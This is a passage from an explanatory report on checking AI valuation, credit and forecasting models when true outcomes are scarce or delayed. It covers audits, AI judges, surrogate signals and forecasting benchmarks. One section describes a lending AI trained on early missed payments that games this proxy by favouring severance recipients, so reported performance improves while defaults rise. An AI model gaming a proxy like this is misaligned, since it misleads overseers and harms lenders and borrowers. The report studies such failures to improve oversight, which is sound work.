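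Yes-or-no outcomes carry less information. If an AI gives each of 80 borrowers a 10% risk of default and 8 of them default, the true average risk could be anywhere from about 5% to 19%. A lender that priced its loans for a 10% risk could therefore be charging far too much or losing money.

### Eighty sales that count as 17

These margins assume that each sale is independent evidence, but sales in the same quarter are affected by the same conditions. If buyers are unusually optimistic that spring, or the market adjustment for the quarter is wrong, all the signed errors shift in the same direction.

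Suppose 20 buildings sell in each of four quarters, and any two errors from the same quarter have a correlation of 0.2. One-fifth of the variance then comes from a shock shared by the whole quarter, with a standard deviation of about 7%. A shared shock of that size is not extreme, since the average signed error in Cannon and Cole's data ranged from −11.0% for appraisals made in 2008 to +11.6% for those made in 2006.

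The *effective sample size* is the number of independent sales that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of sales in each quarter and *r* is the correlation. Here it is 80 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 17, and the margin grows from 3.5 to 7.7 points.

More sales in the same four quarters would hardly help. With 200 sales a quarter instead of 20, the effective sample size would rise only to 19.6, and no number of sales could raise it above 20. Spreading the same 80 sales over 16 quarters would raise it to 44 and cut the margin to 4.7 points, but that would take four years, and the operator would probably have replaced the model by then.

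The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows the correlation. An overseer who has to estimate it from four quarterly averages should use a wider margin, about 12.5 points in this example. Even that may be too narrow, because booms and slumps last longer than a quarter and make neighboring quarters correlated too.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

For a lender, the average error may matter less than the occasional disaster, such as a building that sells for less than half its valuation. Suppose none of the 80 sales is a disaster. If the true rate were 3.7%, the chance of seeing none in 80 independent cases would be 0.963⁸⁰, or about 5%. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3.7%, which still allows up to 37 disasters among the 1,000 buildings. When there are no disasters in the sample, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly this limit.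 A single disaster in the 80 would raise the limit to 5.8%.

| Sales checked | Margin on average bias, independent sales | Margin if the sales fall in four quarters with a correlation of 0.2 | Highest disaster rate consistent with seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0 points | 9.4 points | 13.9% |
| 80 | 3.5 points | 7.7 points | 3.7% |
| 320 | 1.8 points | 7.2 points | 0.9% |
| 800 | 1.1 points | 7.1 points | 0.4% |

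An overseer would need about 3,000 sales without a disastrous valuation to show that fewer than one valuation in 1,000 is disastrous. At 80 sales a year, that would take more than 37 years.

The last column assumes that disasters are independent, but they are likely to come in groups. An AI that goes badly wrong only in a credit crunch will have no disasters in a calm year, whether 80 buildings sell or 8,000. The overseer can conclude only that the disaster rate *in conditions like last year's* is probably below 3.7%. To learn how the AI performs in a credit crunch before one happens, the overseer would have to test it on a past or invented one, and the AI may remember a past one.

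### Adding an AI judge's scores

When outcomes are expensive, a tempting way to get more evidence is to have another AI grade the cases nobody has checked. *Prediction-powered inference* is a method for doing this without having to trust the grader. It averages the AI judge's scores over many cases, then corrects that average using the few cases where the truth is known:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ*f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ(*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ).

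Here *f* is the judge's score and *y* is the true score. The first sum covers the *N* unchecked cases and the second covers the *n* checked ones.

For example, suppose an AI extracts the rent terms from 1,000 leases before valuing the buildings. A lawyer has to read the lease to tell whether an extract is right, so the lawyer checks only 100 extracts, drawn at random, and passes 78. An LLM judge passes 86 of the same 100, so its pass rate is 8 points too high. It passes 85% of the other 900. Subtracting 8 points gives a corrected estimate that about 77% of the extracts are right.

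Without the correction, the judge's average would look very precise. A pass rate of about 85% over 1,000 extracts has a margin of error of only 2.2 points, and the corrected figure falls outside that range. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, warn that treating predictions as real data can shift a result and understate its uncertainty even when the predictions are highly accurate.

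The sales-based correction in the previous section works the same way, with the AI's valuations in place of the judge's scores. It can estimate the buildings' average value much more precisely than sale prices alone. If the buildings' values have a standard deviation of $10 million, 80 randomly chosen sale prices would estimate the average value only to within $2.2 million. If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of $1.6 million, averaging its valuations of all 1,000 buildings and correcting for its average error on the 80 that sold would reduce that margin to about $0.35 million.

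The valuations can't help to measure their own error in this way. That takes a judge that can tell which valuations are wrong.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the checks

Suppose the operator replaces the AI that reads the leases with a better one, and the lawyer and the same judge each review 100 of the new AI's extracts.

| Result for 100 extracts | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer and judge both pass | 75 | 85 |
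| Only the judge passes | 11 | 9 |
| Only the lawyer passes | 3 | 3 |
| Lawyer and judge both fail | 11 | 3 |
| Margin from the lawyer's checks alone | 8.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Margin after adding the judge's scores | 7.5 points | 6.9 points |

The judge agrees with the lawyer slightly more often about the new AI, 88 times compared with 86, yet adding its scores now makes the margin wider. It caught 11 of the old AI's 22 mistakes but catches only 3 of the new one's 12. Most of the agreement comes from extracts that are right, and a judge that passed every extract from the new AI would agree with the lawyer just as often.

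A refinement called PPI++ avoids this harm by giving the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1 that minimizes the margin. The best weight here is about 0.6 for the old AI and 0.4 for the new one, which reduces the margins to 6.9 and 6.1 points. The lawyer's 100 checks then give as precise an estimate as about 138 checks without the judge's scores for the old AI, but only 109 for the new one.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any such method can achieve. For pass-or-fail scores and randomly drawn checks, no unbiased method can make the checks worth more than

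1 ÷ (1 − *r*²)

times their number, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Having the judge score a million more cases does not raise this limit. They then proved that *r*² is at most one-half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that situation, the judge can at best halve the number of checks needed.

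The new AI, which makes 12 mistakes in 100 extracts, shows why. A judge that is no more accurate gets at least 12 of its 100 verdicts wrong. Even if it catches all 12 mistakes, it must also reject at least 12 good extracts, so at least half of its rejections are false alarms. In this best case, the lawyer's 100 checks would be as informative as 176 checks without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how far AI judges could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed with the models of 2024, using a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the reduction was less than a factor of two, and often far less, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's stated probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little. Both judges and the models they judge have since improved,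 but the proof depends only on how the two compare.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. According to Dorner and colleagues, if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a set of checks could be as informative as one up to four times its size. Checking a rent figure against the lease may be that much easier than finding it in a 90-page document. It is harder to see why judging an estimate of a building's value would be easier than making one.

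They also found that an uncorrected judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and both are right whenever the judge is. They can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as mistakes, so the better model gets the lower score.

A poor judge is a particular risk when there are very few checks, because the method has to use them to estimate how much weight to give the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for bell-curve data, PPI++ beats the checks alone only if the correlation between the judge's ratings and the checked outcomes exceeds 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of checks. That threshold is about 0.11 with 80 checks and about 0.35 with 10.

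### When the checked cases are not a random sample

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors, on average, on the checked cases as on the rest. This is true, apart from sampling error, if the checked cases were drawn at random, but it may not be if they are just the ones whose outcomes happened to arrive.

Song and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They took 46,418 housing records with known prices and hid some of the prices, so that the prices of expensive homes were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as the others to stay visible. They used five versions of prediction-powered inference, and an ordinary analysis of the visible prices alone, to estimate how price relates to income, road length and brightness at night. All six methods gave biased results, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

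The test covered regression coefficients rather than averages, but an average is no more reliable. In the earlier selection model with a ρ of 0.3, sold buildings fetch 8.9% more than an unbiased AI's figures. From 80 sales, the overseer would report a bias of about 8.9%, give or take 3.5 points, although the true bias is zero. With 800 sales out of 10,000 buildings, the margin would shrink to about 1.1 points, but the estimate would still be about 8.9%, because the margin measures only sampling error.

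A margin can also be misleading when the judge was trained on the checked cases. As with sales chasing, the judge will do unusually well on those cases, so the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping". In one of their tests, with 1,000 outside training cases and 1,000 checked ones, 90% intervals for two of the coefficients contained the true value only about half the time. When they kept the checked cases out of the training data, the intervals did so close to 90% of the time.

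An overseer who can't set aside any checked cases can use *cross-fitting*, which means splitting the cases into groups and scoring each group with a judge trained only on the others.

### Drawing a random audit

A random audit removes the selection problem, because the overseer chooses at random which outcomes to learn. Without such an audit, the conclusion depends on assumptions about how AI models behave in different settings, as Dell and Rambachan point out.

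A small random audit can give a more accurate estimate than a larger set of selected outcomes. With the same 16% standard deviation, 30 random audits would have a margin of error of 5.7 points, compared with 3.5 for 80 sales, but the estimate from sales also has a selection bias of unknown size. If that bias exceeds about 2.3 points, the audits are more accurate on average, provided an audit reveals the outcome as well as a sale does. In the selection model, a ρ of only 0.08 would produce a bias that large.

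A simple audit could run as follows:

1. List every frozen estimate the overseer wants to vouch for, including those for refused applicants and abandoned deals.
2. Set each case's chance of selection. No case may have a chance of zero.
3. Draw the cases with a random number generator after closing the list. Someone other than the operator should do this and keep the generator's starting number, so that others can repeat the draw.
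4. Find out the outcome for every case drawn.
5. Weight each result by 1 ÷ its chance of selection.

Audits tend to go wrong at step 4. Suppose the overseer draws 80 buildings for inspection to check the AI's records for serious errors, and 8 owners refuse. Replacing them with 8 willing owners reintroduces selection bias, since owners with something to hide are more likely to refuse. If the inspectors find serious errors in the records for 4 of the other 72 buildings, the rate for the full 80 could be anywhere from 5% (4 ÷ 80), if none of the 8 have serious errors, to 15% (12 ÷ 80), if all of them do. The overseer should report that range, or spend money on persuading the 8 owners instead of on further inspections.

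Step 2 rules out a zero chance of being checked because audits of one group provide little evidence about a group that nobody has checked. In *Resolution Is Not Accessibility*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026) audited an image classifier that had to work on pictures of clothes, both upright and rotated by 20 degrees. They met their target for precision when they checked some of each kind, but never when they checked only upright pictures, however many they checked.

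It is also better to audit a few cases every month than 80 in December. Monthly audits cover more market conditions and start to provide evidence about a new model version soon after its release.

### Checking high-stakes cases more often

A plain random draw consists mostly of ordinary cases. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 buildings are large and account for half the total value. A draw of 80 will include about 8 of them, which leaves a margin of about 11 points on their average error. If the overseer instead drew 40 of the 100 large buildings and 40 of the 900 others, the margin for the large buildings would be at most 5 points.

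The results need reweighting, because a large building now has a 40% chance of selection and any other building has a 4.4% chance. Each audited large building therefore counts as 2.5 buildings, and each other audited building as 22.5. If the average signed error is −8% for the large buildings and −1% for the rest, the average across all buildings is 0.1 × −8% + 0.9 × −1%, or −1.7%. The unweighted average of the 80 audits is −4.5%, which would overstate the AI's bias on a typical building.

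It happens to be the right answer for the portfolio's total value, half of which is in large buildings. An overseer should decide which average matters before choosing the audit sample. The uneven draw also widens the margin on the average for all 1,000 buildings from 3.5 to 4.5 points.

The same approach helps find rare disasters, but it is less useful for showing that few remain. Suppose an LLM judge marks 50 of the 1,000 valuations as suspicious. The overseer audits all 50 and finds 6 disasters, then audits 30 of the other 950 and finds none. A random draw of 80 would have missed most of those 6. But 30 clean audits still allow a disaster rate of up to 9.5% among the valuations that the judge did not mark, or about 90 more buildings. An overseer who wants to fix mistakes should therefore audit mainly the suspicious cases, but certifying that disasters are rare requires many audits of the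 cases that look fine.

### When the audit yields only an opinion

An audit can establish whether the rent in a lease extract is correct, because the lease states it, but it usually can't establish a building's true value. Paying for a second appraisal gives the overseer another estimate, with its own errors.

The overseer can measure some of those errors by sending two appraisers to the same building without showing either the other's figure. Suppose the differences between their figures across 30 buildings have a standard deviation of 14%. If their errors are independent and equally large, each appraiser's errors have a standard deviation of about 10% (14% ÷ √2). If the gap between the AI and a single appraiser has a standard deviation of 17%, the AI's own errors have a standard deviation of about 14% (√(17² − 10²)).

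This removes only the errors that the two appraisers don't share. If both rely on last year's sales, they may agree closely and still both be 20% too high.

Sales can help correct the shared part. Suppose the appraisals in a random audit average 3% below the AI's figures, and buildings that sell go for 2.3% more than their appraisals, the average Cannon and Cole found for outside appraisers. Market value is then about 0.97 × 1.023 = 0.992 times the AI's figure, so the AI is slightly too high.

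The overseer now only has to assume that appraisers make the same average error on sold and unsold buildings. That may be easier to defend than assuming this about the AI, since an appraiser who visits the building sees more of what affects its price. But the correction has to be recent. If the audit took place in 2008, when buildings sold for 20.2% less than their outside appraisals, the same calculation would put market value 23% below the AI's figure.

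Experts can also be less accurate than the system they are checking. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to any error-prone evaluator, including poorly instructed people. If the appraisers are less accurate than the AI, a large gap between their valuations may come more from the appraisers' errors than from the AI's. It is then more useful to have the appraisers check facts with definite answers, such as the floor area, the vacant space and the state of the roof. If they find that the AI has the wrong floor area for 10% of the buildings, that is a problem whatever the buildings are worth.

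### The American rule on automated valuations

US law already requires random checks of some valuations made by *automated valuation models*, which are programs that estimate a property's value. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, directed federal agencies to set quality standards for the models that mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value borrowers' homes. Six agencies jointly issued the final rule, which was published on 7 August 2024 (FHFA, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, 2024). It took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators And Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025).

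According to FDIC's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, lenders must have policies and controls designed to:

- give a high level of confidence in the estimates;
- guard against data manipulation;
- try to prevent conflicts of interest;
- "require random sample testing and reviews";
- comply with the laws against discrimination.

The version for credit unions, in eCFR's *Quality control standards*, still included the clause on random testing in June 2026.

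The rule does not specify a sample size, an acceptable error, a method for drawing the sample, or what to compare the estimates with. The agencies left these open so that each lender could fit its controls to its size and risks and change them as the technology changed. Most commenters on the proposal supported this flexibility. As a result, two lenders can both comply with the rule but learn very different amounts about their models.

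A lender could, for example, test its model on a random sample of recent home sales. That sample would leave out homes whose owners are refinancing, which may account for many of the model's estimates. A random sample of all the estimates would include those homes. But they have no recent sale price, so the lender would have to compare the estimates with appraisals, with the difficulties of checking one opinion against another.

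The rule also covers only a borrower's main home, so the 1,000 commercial buildings in the running example fall outside it. It applies when a lender decides whether to make or change a loan, or when an issuer makes certain decisions about packaging loans into securities, but not when a lender uses a model only to monitor loans it has already made. A bank that revalues its whole mortgage book by computer every quarter therefore has no duty under this rule to test those estimates at random.

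Some commenters warned that community banks and small credit unions would have too few cases for meaningful statistical tests of discrimination. Having few cases also limits tests of accuracy. If a model's errors were as scattered as those in the running example, a credit union that checked 20 valuations a year could estimate the model's average bias only to within 7 points.

Several commenters wanted an independent body to test the models. The agencies agreed that independent testers could help, but did not create such a body and left lenders free to hire their own. A tester that pooled random samples from 40 small lenders using the same version of a model would have 800 cases, enough to measure the model's average bias to within about 1.1 points if the errors were independent. But with only 20 cases from each lender, the tester could fail to detect that a model that worked well in most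 places was badly wrong in one lender's town.

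## Using early signals in place of late outcomes

A random audit can reveal only facts that already exist, so it can't show today whether a borrower will default in 2029. An overseer who needs an answer sooner has to use the evidence available so far, which may be the first few cases to resolve or an early sign such as a missed payment, and both can mislead.

### Scoring only what has resolved

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events that may happen by 31 December, and 30 of them do. By the end of June, 15 have happened. Only those 15 questions are settled, because the other events could still happen. The model's Brier score on the 15 is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%. After 31 December, its score on all 100 questions will be 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

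The June scores can also rank models in the wrong order. A model that gives every event a 90% chance scores 0.01 in June, far better than the first model, but 0.57 in December.

The bias reverses when a question asks whether something will last. "Will this company still be solvent on 31 December?" can settle early only as a "no". Similarly, a three-year loan can default in its first year but can't count as repaid until the third, unless the borrower repays early.

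The simplest remedy is to group questions into *cohorts* with the same deadline and score none of them until the deadline has passed. An operator who can't wait can ask the model at the start for forecasts for several dates. If the model also gave each event a 16% chance of happening by 30 June, the operator can score all 100 of those forecasts on 1 July. The score, about 0.13, is fair, but it measures skill at six months instead of twelve.

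The other remedy is to model the delay. If half the events in past cohorts happened in the first half of the period, 15 events by June point to 30 by December, which agrees with the model's 30%. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this outcome-maturity modeling and warns that it fails if the pattern of arrival changes. If three-quarters of this year's events had happened by June, the final count would be 20, and 30% would be too high. Even with a stable pattern, 15 events out of 100 is a noisy count, so the estimate of 30 has a 95% margin of error of about 14 either way.

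Cases that resolve early may also differ in kind from the rest. Cardholders may notice a stolen $2,000 within a day and a stolen $4 only when the statement arrives. A fraud model that catches large thefts better than small ones will then look more accurate in the first week than it is. Filling in the open cases with the model's own probabilities does not solve this, because that assumes the accuracy the score is supposed to measure.

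### When an early measurement can stand in for the outcome

Medical researchers often can't wait to see how long patients survive, so they measure something sooner, such as the size of a tumor. They call such a measurement a *surrogate* if it can replace the final outcome when they estimate a treatment's effect. For an overseer, the treatment could be the switch to a new AI model.

Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to its old approval model or a new one, and each model approves the same number. The lender cares about defaults within three years. After six months, 8% of the old model's borrowers and 6% of the new model's have missed a payment. Among the lender's older loans, 40% of borrowers who missed an early payment went on to default, compared with 5% of the others. The predicted default rate is therefore 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 5% = 7.8% for the old model and 7.1% for the new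 one.

This prediction is a simple *surrogate index*. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many early measurements into one predicted outcome. They show that the effect on the index equals the effect on the real outcome under three conditions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: given what is on record, which model an applicant gets has nothing to do with how that applicant would have behaved under either. Random assignment ensures this.
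- *Surrogacy*: among borrowers with the same record and the same early payments, those the new model approved are no more or less likely to default than those the old one approved. This fails if the new model picks people who pay for six months and then stop.
- *Comparability*: early payments predict default equally well in the old loans and the new ones. This fails if a recession has begun since the lender made the old loans.

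The lender can't check the second condition with the data it has. It doesn't yet know the new borrowers' final outcomes, and its older loans can't show what the new model would have done.

An unrecorded factor that affects both the early measurements and the outcome can also make the index mispredict a treatment's effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements. Savings, for example, help a borrower avoid both early missed payments and later default. If the lender sent text reminders that reduced missed payments but did not change anyone's savings, defaults would fall by less than the index predicts.

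### Predicting nine years of employment from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a 1980s California program that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers then hid Riverside's later outcomes and tried to predict that figure. They used data on 13,725 people from three other trial sites, ignoring who had received the program, to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to long-run employment. They applied this relationship to Riverside's early data. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

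| Quarters of Riverside data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

Riverside pushed participants to take any job quickly, so the program had a large early effect that later faded. The naive estimate did not account for the fading. The index gave close to the right answer after six quarters, seven and a half years before the last outcomes arrived.

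A researcher at the time would not have known that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the index gave an estimate of 4.2 points with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% interval, about 3.4 to 5.0, was narrow but excluded the true effect.

Athey and colleagues also used the full data to test the conditions directly. With six quarters of early data, they found no significant violation of surrogacy, but comparability failed. Average employment was 1.1 points lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same records and early results, a statistically significant difference. The index still did well in this case. Without assuming surrogacy, the data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so nearly all of the index's precision comes from that assumption.

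Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Nobody has yet built a comparable library for AI valuations or risk scores.

### Early signals that an AI learns to improve

Online companies have more experience with this problem than most, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about what users do months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They also found that a measure's early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value.

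The job-training trial doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its early effect had the right sign, though it was nearly twice the right size. Someone deciding whether to launch a feature may need only the sign, but a lender that sets interest rates from a predicted default rate also needs the size.

In a few experiments, the early effect later reversed. When Facebook switched off some quality controls for a random group of users, including those against clickbait, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of viewing time in the first three weeks, but after three months viewing was higher than in the comparison group. The evidence that such reversals are rare has a selection problem. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so these experiments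 seldom produce a long-run result.

A proxy becomes less reliable once someone tries to improve it. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a team finds that users who are active after 7 days are often still active after 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, it raises 7-day activity without necessarily changing 60-day activity.

Training an AI on a proxy can do the same thing much more thoroughly. Suppose the lender trains its next model to minimize early missed payments, and the model learns to favor people who have just received severance pay. These applicants have enough cash for six months, but 20% of them default later. They now make up 30 of every 100 borrowers, and none of them misses an early payment. Four of the other 70 do, and the old default rates still apply to that group. The index predicts a default rate of 6.4%, but the actual rate is 10.9% (6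 defaults among the 30 severance recipients, 1.6 among the four who missed an early payment, and 3.3 among the remaining 66).

Early missed payments have halved from 8% under the first model to 4%, but defaults have risen from 7.8% to 10.9%. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases like this, where the early signal improves while the outcome gets worse. A forecasting AI trained to match the current crowd forecast could fail in a way that is harder to notice, because it would repeat the crowd's mistakes and still score well whenever the overseer used the crowd forecast as a proxy.

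Optimizing for an early signal can also fail to improve results, even if it doesn't make them worse. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a targeting policy optimized directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

An overseer can keep at least one early signal out of the AI's training and check whether it still agrees with the others. In the example, the lender could track borrowers' bank balances, which would start falling before the payments stopped. The overseer also needs to recheck the link between signal and outcome for each new model, which requires following some cases to the end. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a surrogate can't be validated without some long-run experiments.

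### Monitoring a fraud model before the outcomes arrive

Banks often can't wait for outcomes before deciding whether a model still works, so they watch its inputs and scores for changes. A common measure is the *population stability index*, which compares the share of cases in each score band with the share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 indicates a significant shift, but this threshold can miss large changes. If a lender uses two risk bands and the share of applicants in the high-risk band doubles from 10% to 20%, the PSI is only 0.08.

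Solozobov proposes seven kinds of proxy for models in fraud detection, credit scoring and medicine. They include changes in scores, changes in inputs, the model's own uncertainty, disagreement between models, and operational signs such as complaints and manual reviews. Solozobov tested only the first three, and only on fraud data, which covered 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent.

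Solozobov trained a deliberately simple model on the first 30 days and divided the rest into five windows. The first scenario left the transactions unchanged. The second added random noise to three inputs, the third changed both inputs and outcomes, and the fourth left the inputs alone but relabeled a growing number of fraudulent transactions as legitimate. Solozobov used the monitors to compute a score between 0 and 1 for how well the available evidence supported continued use of the model. The table gives results for the last window. F1 combines the share of fraud the model catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

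| Scenario | Model's actual F1 | Evidence score from the monitors |
|---|---|---|
| No added change | 0.142 | 0.294 |
| Noise in the inputs | 0.123 | 0.105 |
| Inputs and outcomes changed | 0.041 | 0.159 |
| Only the outcomes changed | 0.008 | 0.294 |

The monitors detected the change in all five windows when the inputs had changed, and in none when only the outcomes had. They gave their lowest score to the scenario with added noise, which had barely hurt the model. When the model had become almost useless, they gave exactly the same score as when nothing had changed. (Part of that fall in F1 comes from the relabeling itself, which made fraud much rarer.)

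We can't infer much about ordinary use from either detection rate. The monitors don't use outcomes, so they could not detect a change that affected only outcomes. The 100% rate overstates what a bank could detect, because Solozobov counted a detection when the score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same window without the added change. A bank has no unaltered copy of this month's transactions to compare with. The score also fell from 0.751 to 0.294 even in the scenario with no added change, mostly because the known outcomes were getting older and scarcer.

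For an AI that values buildings, monitoring the inputs could detect a rise in vacancies. But it would miss a rise in the yearly return that buyers demand, which lowers a building's value without changing its records. Detecting that rise requires evidence about buyers.

### Signs of trouble when few buildings sell

Fisher proposes five such signs for appraisers, called Valuation Support Indicators. They are meant for markets with too few sales to show where prices are going:

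| Indicator | When it suggests a lower value |
|---|---|
| Public market | Share prices of listed property companies imply that investors demand higher returns than the appraisal assumes |
| Marketing time | Buildings take much longer to sell than the usual three to six months |
| Bid–ask spread | The gap between asking prices and offers widens from the usual 5–8% to 15% or more |
| Number of sales | Sales fall below, for example, 60% of their five-year average |
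| Model divergence | A credible automated valuation is well below the appraiser's range |

The appraiser still produces a range of values by the usual methods, then uses the indicators to choose a value within it. If the range is $9.2 million to $10 million and offers have fallen far below asking prices, the appraiser would choose a figure near $9.2 million.

Listed property companies' shares may provide the earliest warning. In Fisher's comparison, their cumulative return turned negative in early 2007, while private property funds' stayed positive until the third quarter of 2008. But share prices fell further and then recovered more, and they reflect each company's debt and management as well as its buildings. In a more recent comparison, share prices implied returns 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than appraisals did. Using those higher returns to value a building that earns $500,000 a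 year would reduce a $10 million valuation to between $8.3 million and $9.1 million.

Fisher presents the indicators as a proposal and reports no test of whether they would have made past appraisals more accurate. All five give reasons only to lower a value, so they could not have corrected the appraisals of 2004 to 2006, which Cannon and Cole found were too low. The five also tend to appear together in a slump, so an overseer shouldn't count them as five separate pieces of evidence.

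The fifth indicator also requires appraisers to see the AI's figure, so their valuations can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

An overseer could test the other four indicators by recording them every quarter alongside the frozen valuations, then checking whether buildings sold for less than the AI's figures after the indicators showed stress. Until that record exists, using the indicators to widen the margin of error is safer than using them to adjust the valuations.

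Fisher also notes that in a weak market, fund managers may refuse offers for their buildings without telling their appraisers. A refused offer of $8.8 million for a building valued at $10 million still shows what at least one buyer was willing to pay. An operator who collected refused offers would learn something about buildings that don't sell, which sales data don't cover.

### AI forecasters and human experts

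For forecasts, an overseer can avoid proxies by choosing questions that resolve soon, which also makes it possible to train an AI on real outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events. For each question, the model received only articles from before a cutoff date and made four forecasts. A second AI with access to later news decided whether the event had happened.

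The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 60% for an event that happened earned −0.51, and one of 30% earned −1.20. Training then favored the reasoning behind the better forecasts among the four.

Turtel and colleagues tested the model on later questions, including 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Before training, its Brier score on these was 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50%. Training reduced the score to 0.179, while a version of Qwen3 seven times as large scored 0.211. Training also reduced the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often the events happened, from 22 to 10 percentage points.

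All the questions resolved within days or weeks. Turtel and colleagues also discarded generated questions that the second AI couldn't resolve with confidence, so the training questions leave out some unclear cases that an overseer might care about.

AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans on questions of this kind. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared leading models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reached a similar view, after arguing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the public results support the same conclusion.

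The latest results come from a Metaculus tournament. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings, humans took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

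Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the 0.26-point gap, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the professionals' true advantage could be from about −6 to +6.5 points. That range includes a modest lead for either side but excludes a lead as large as the one the humans had in mid-2025.

### From weeks to years

None of these results shows that an AI can forecast ten years ahead. ForecastBench includes questions with ten-year horizons, but it started only in 2024, so the first of them will not resolve before 2034. No study seems to have directly tested whether the forecasters who do best over weeks also do best over years.

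Some skills should carry over from short-range to long-range questions, because forecasters at any horizon have to read the question carefully, find out how often similar events have happened and avoid overconfidence. But short-range questions give little practice in judging slow change, because most things stay as they are over a few weeks.

Suppose an event has a steady 1% chance of happening each month. Its chance of happening within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. A model that estimates the monthly chance at 2% will put the ten-year chance at 91%. On one-month questions, this mistake adds only 0.0001 to the model's expected Brier score, and an overseer would need more than 1,000 independent questions to detect it reliably. On the ten-year question, the model is off by 21 percentage points. The monthly chance may also change over the decade, and one-month questions don't test whether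 a model can forecast that change.

The existing evidence on horizons is indirect. Zhang and Stadie found that most models do worse on events further beyond their training cutoff, which suggests that accuracy declines with distance, but their questions don't extend to years. The job-training study shows that 18 months of data can predict a nine-year result. It succeeded because the researchers had nine years of outcomes from other places, which showed them how early results related to later ones. Nobody has a comparable record for AI forecasts, since language models have been capable of useful forecasting for only a few years. Backtests on older events could provide one only if the models had not already been exposed to the outcomes.

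An overseer can start building that record now by asking every model the same questions at several horizons, such as three months, two years and ten years, and saving the answers unchanged. Forecasts from retired models remain useful because the aim is to learn whether models that score well at three months also score well at two years. The first estimates of this relationship will be rough. A correlation of 0.5 across 20 models would have a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77, and the interval should be wider than that because the models share much of their training data.

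Sigerson and colleagues' participants found that surrogates generally work only for the kind of experiment they come from, and that a surrogate learned from notification experiments can mislead when applied to ranking experiments. Similarly, a link between short-term and long-term forecasts of elections and inflation might not hold for forecasts of an office building's value.

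## Agreement, consistency and peer prediction as checks without outcomes

Some estimates will never have an outcome, or even an early signal linked to one. An overseer can still check them against each other, a second opinion or the rules of logic. Each of these checks can expose mistakes, but an AI can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### When two judges agree

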